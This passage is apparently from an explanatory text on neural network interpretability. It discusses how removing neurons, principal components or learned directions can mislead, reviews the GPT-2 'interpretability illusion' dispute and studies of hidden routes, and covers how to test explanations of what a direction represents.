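| Neuron 2 | (x, 0, x) | x |
| Neuron 3 | (x, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (x/2, −x/2, x) | 0 |

Removing the direction destroys the output as completely as removing neuron 3 does, because it activates the previously inactive neuron 2, which cancels the signal from neuron 3.

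Principal components have some protection against this. Mean replacement of a set of components moves the activations along any direction u by a mean square of

sum of λᵢ(vᵢ·u)² over the removed components,

where vᵢ is a component and λᵢ its variance. The natural variance along u is the same sum over all the components, so it is at least as large. Removing components therefore never moves the activations along any direction by more, on average, than they already vary along it. In the example, neuron 2 has no variance, so removing a component that has some variance can't activate it.

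Neurons lack this protection. If two neurons always have the same activation, their difference is always zero, but removing one makes the difference vary. A later neuron that responds to the difference could then switch on. Learned directions have no general protection either. Even for components, the protection applies only to averages along single directions. For example, if the activations form a ring, removing one of its two components moves some points into the empty middle.

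#### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2-small, using the two-name task that Li and Janson also used. In a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, they trained a direction so that swapping activity along it would make the model favour the wrong name. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one each swap removed.

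| Activity swapped | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The part of the direction that the output weights use | 13.5% |
| The part that the output weights ignore | 0% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping the whole layer slightly increased the lead, but swapping one direction removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. They call the effect an illusion because the swap creates a signal that the layer doesn't normally produce. In a successful case, swapping a direction in the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, removed 140.7% of the lead, and still removed 127.5% after a similar correction.

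Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to neuron 3 in the three-neuron network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of x. Discarding the part of its axis that the output weights map to zero leaves only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject neuron 3 too. They also note that the trained direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to this prediction, so a part is still important if changing it removes half the lead.

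The objection to the test is convincing, but one still can't infer a direction's normal function from the effect of changing it. In the three-neuron network, the swap changes the output by activating neuron 2. To claim that a direction carries a signal in the intact network, an experimenter needs evidence from that network, such as activity that varies and reaches the output.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how one direction can have a larger effect than the whole layer. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If that approximation held for GPT-2's layer, the rest of the layer would have an effect of about −55%, which would almost cancel the trained direction's 46.7%. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find a part that pushes the output one way and leave out the parts that push it back.

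They tested this with distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues had used. When they trained it to match the change the network itself produces, rather than to make the effect as large as possible, most of the excess disappeared. This held just before the output across fourteen language models. An excess alone doesn't prove that a hidden route is involved, since the successful direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

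An experimenter who searches for the direction whose removal lowers accuracy most is subject to this bias. Dey and colleagues avoided it in the AlexNet experiment because they chose components by variance, without looking at accuracy.

#### How often hidden routes matter

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test sentences, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", ranking interventions by distance from the nearest natural activations did worse than guessing at detecting these cases. An intervention that worked through a planted route ranked above one that didn't only 21% to 46% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

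A better test holds every later neuron within its normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test ranked the cases correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it ranked them correctly 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine directions. Hidden routes of the kind their test can detect therefore seem rare unless researchers search for them. Liu and Chen didn't study image classifiers, but the test would be easy to adapt. If accuracy recovers when an experimenter holds the later neurons of a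 damaged AlexNet within their normal ranges, abnormal activity caused at least part of the fall.

### One direction with several meanings

A network's accuracy can depend heavily on a direction that mixes unrelated properties. Suppose a layer represents fur and brightness along two directions 60 degrees apart, and the two properties vary independently and by the same amount. The first principal component lies halfway between the two directions and explains 75% of the variance. The second is at right angles to the first and also mixes both properties. Removing the first component impairs the network's use of both fur and brightness, so it would be wrong to name the component after just one of them.

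Neurons are more likely to be meaningful than random directions are, because randomly rotating AlexNet's axes leaves far fewer recognisable concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* takes this as evidence that training favours the neuron axes. The number of concepts also fell in ten more random rotations of AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on another set of scenes.

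The layer was about as useful after the rotation as before. Retraining the later layers gave an accuracy of 51.7% on the rotated activations and 51.9% on the original ones. Batch normalisation also made far fewer neurons match a concept, while accuracy rose slightly. How well a layer supports classification therefore has to be measured separately from how recognisable its axes are.

The count is generous, because a neuron matched a concept if the 0.5% of places where it was most active overlapped the labelled regions by more than 4% of their combined area. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* shows that such a label can leave out a lot. In ResNet-50, the 100 images out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of the total effect of removing it. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones.

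The human studies by Dey and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues favour principal components and learned directions over neurons. They are better evidence than the rotation test for choosing between these bases, because they compared the bases directly, while the rotation test compared neurons only with random directions. But recognising a gradual change or a common theme is easier than naming everything that a direction responds to. For example, a participant could order the images along the mixed component by their fur without noticing the brightness.

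### From a removal result to an explanation

Morcos and Leavitt argue that interpretability research needs hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, and they show how to improve one in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. The prediction that removing them lowers accuracy is better because it concerns cause and effect.

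A removal experiment is strongest when it specifies the feature and the images it should affect. If a network needs neurons that respond to curves, removing them should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and removing more selective neurons should lower it further. If the network relies more on directions, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. The AlexNet accuracy curves compare neurons with directions, but they don't identify a feature or predict on which images accuracy will fall. Morcos and Leavitt present their version as separating necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments are removals. Testing sufficiency would require a third experiment that keeps only the neurons or directions for curves.

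A description should also predict activity on images that the experimenter did not use to write it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "snowmobile" and "ski". A separate model estimates how strongly each concept is present in a new image, and the weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation. The predictions replace the neuron's real activations as the network runs. A score of 1 means the network's loss on each image is the same as with the real activations, and 0 means the predictions did no better than substituting the neuron's mean activation.

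For ResNet-50, the best descriptions predicted the activations with an average correlation of 0.38 but scored only 0.07 on replacement. Descriptions from three earlier methods scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Errors from the model that estimates the concepts may have lowered the scores, but even the best descriptions left most of the neurons' effects unexplained.

The same test would work for a principal component. Suppose an experimenter thinks that a component tracks fur and that the network uses it to tell dog breeds apart. Mean replacement should then lower accuracy more on dog breeds than on vehicles, and removing another direction with the same variance should not. The experimenter next has people rate the fur in new pictures, predicts each picture's position along the component from the ratings alone, and uses these predictions in place of the mean. Much of the lost accuracy should return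 if the description is right. If none returns, the description has failed, even if the component's images clearly seem to show fur.
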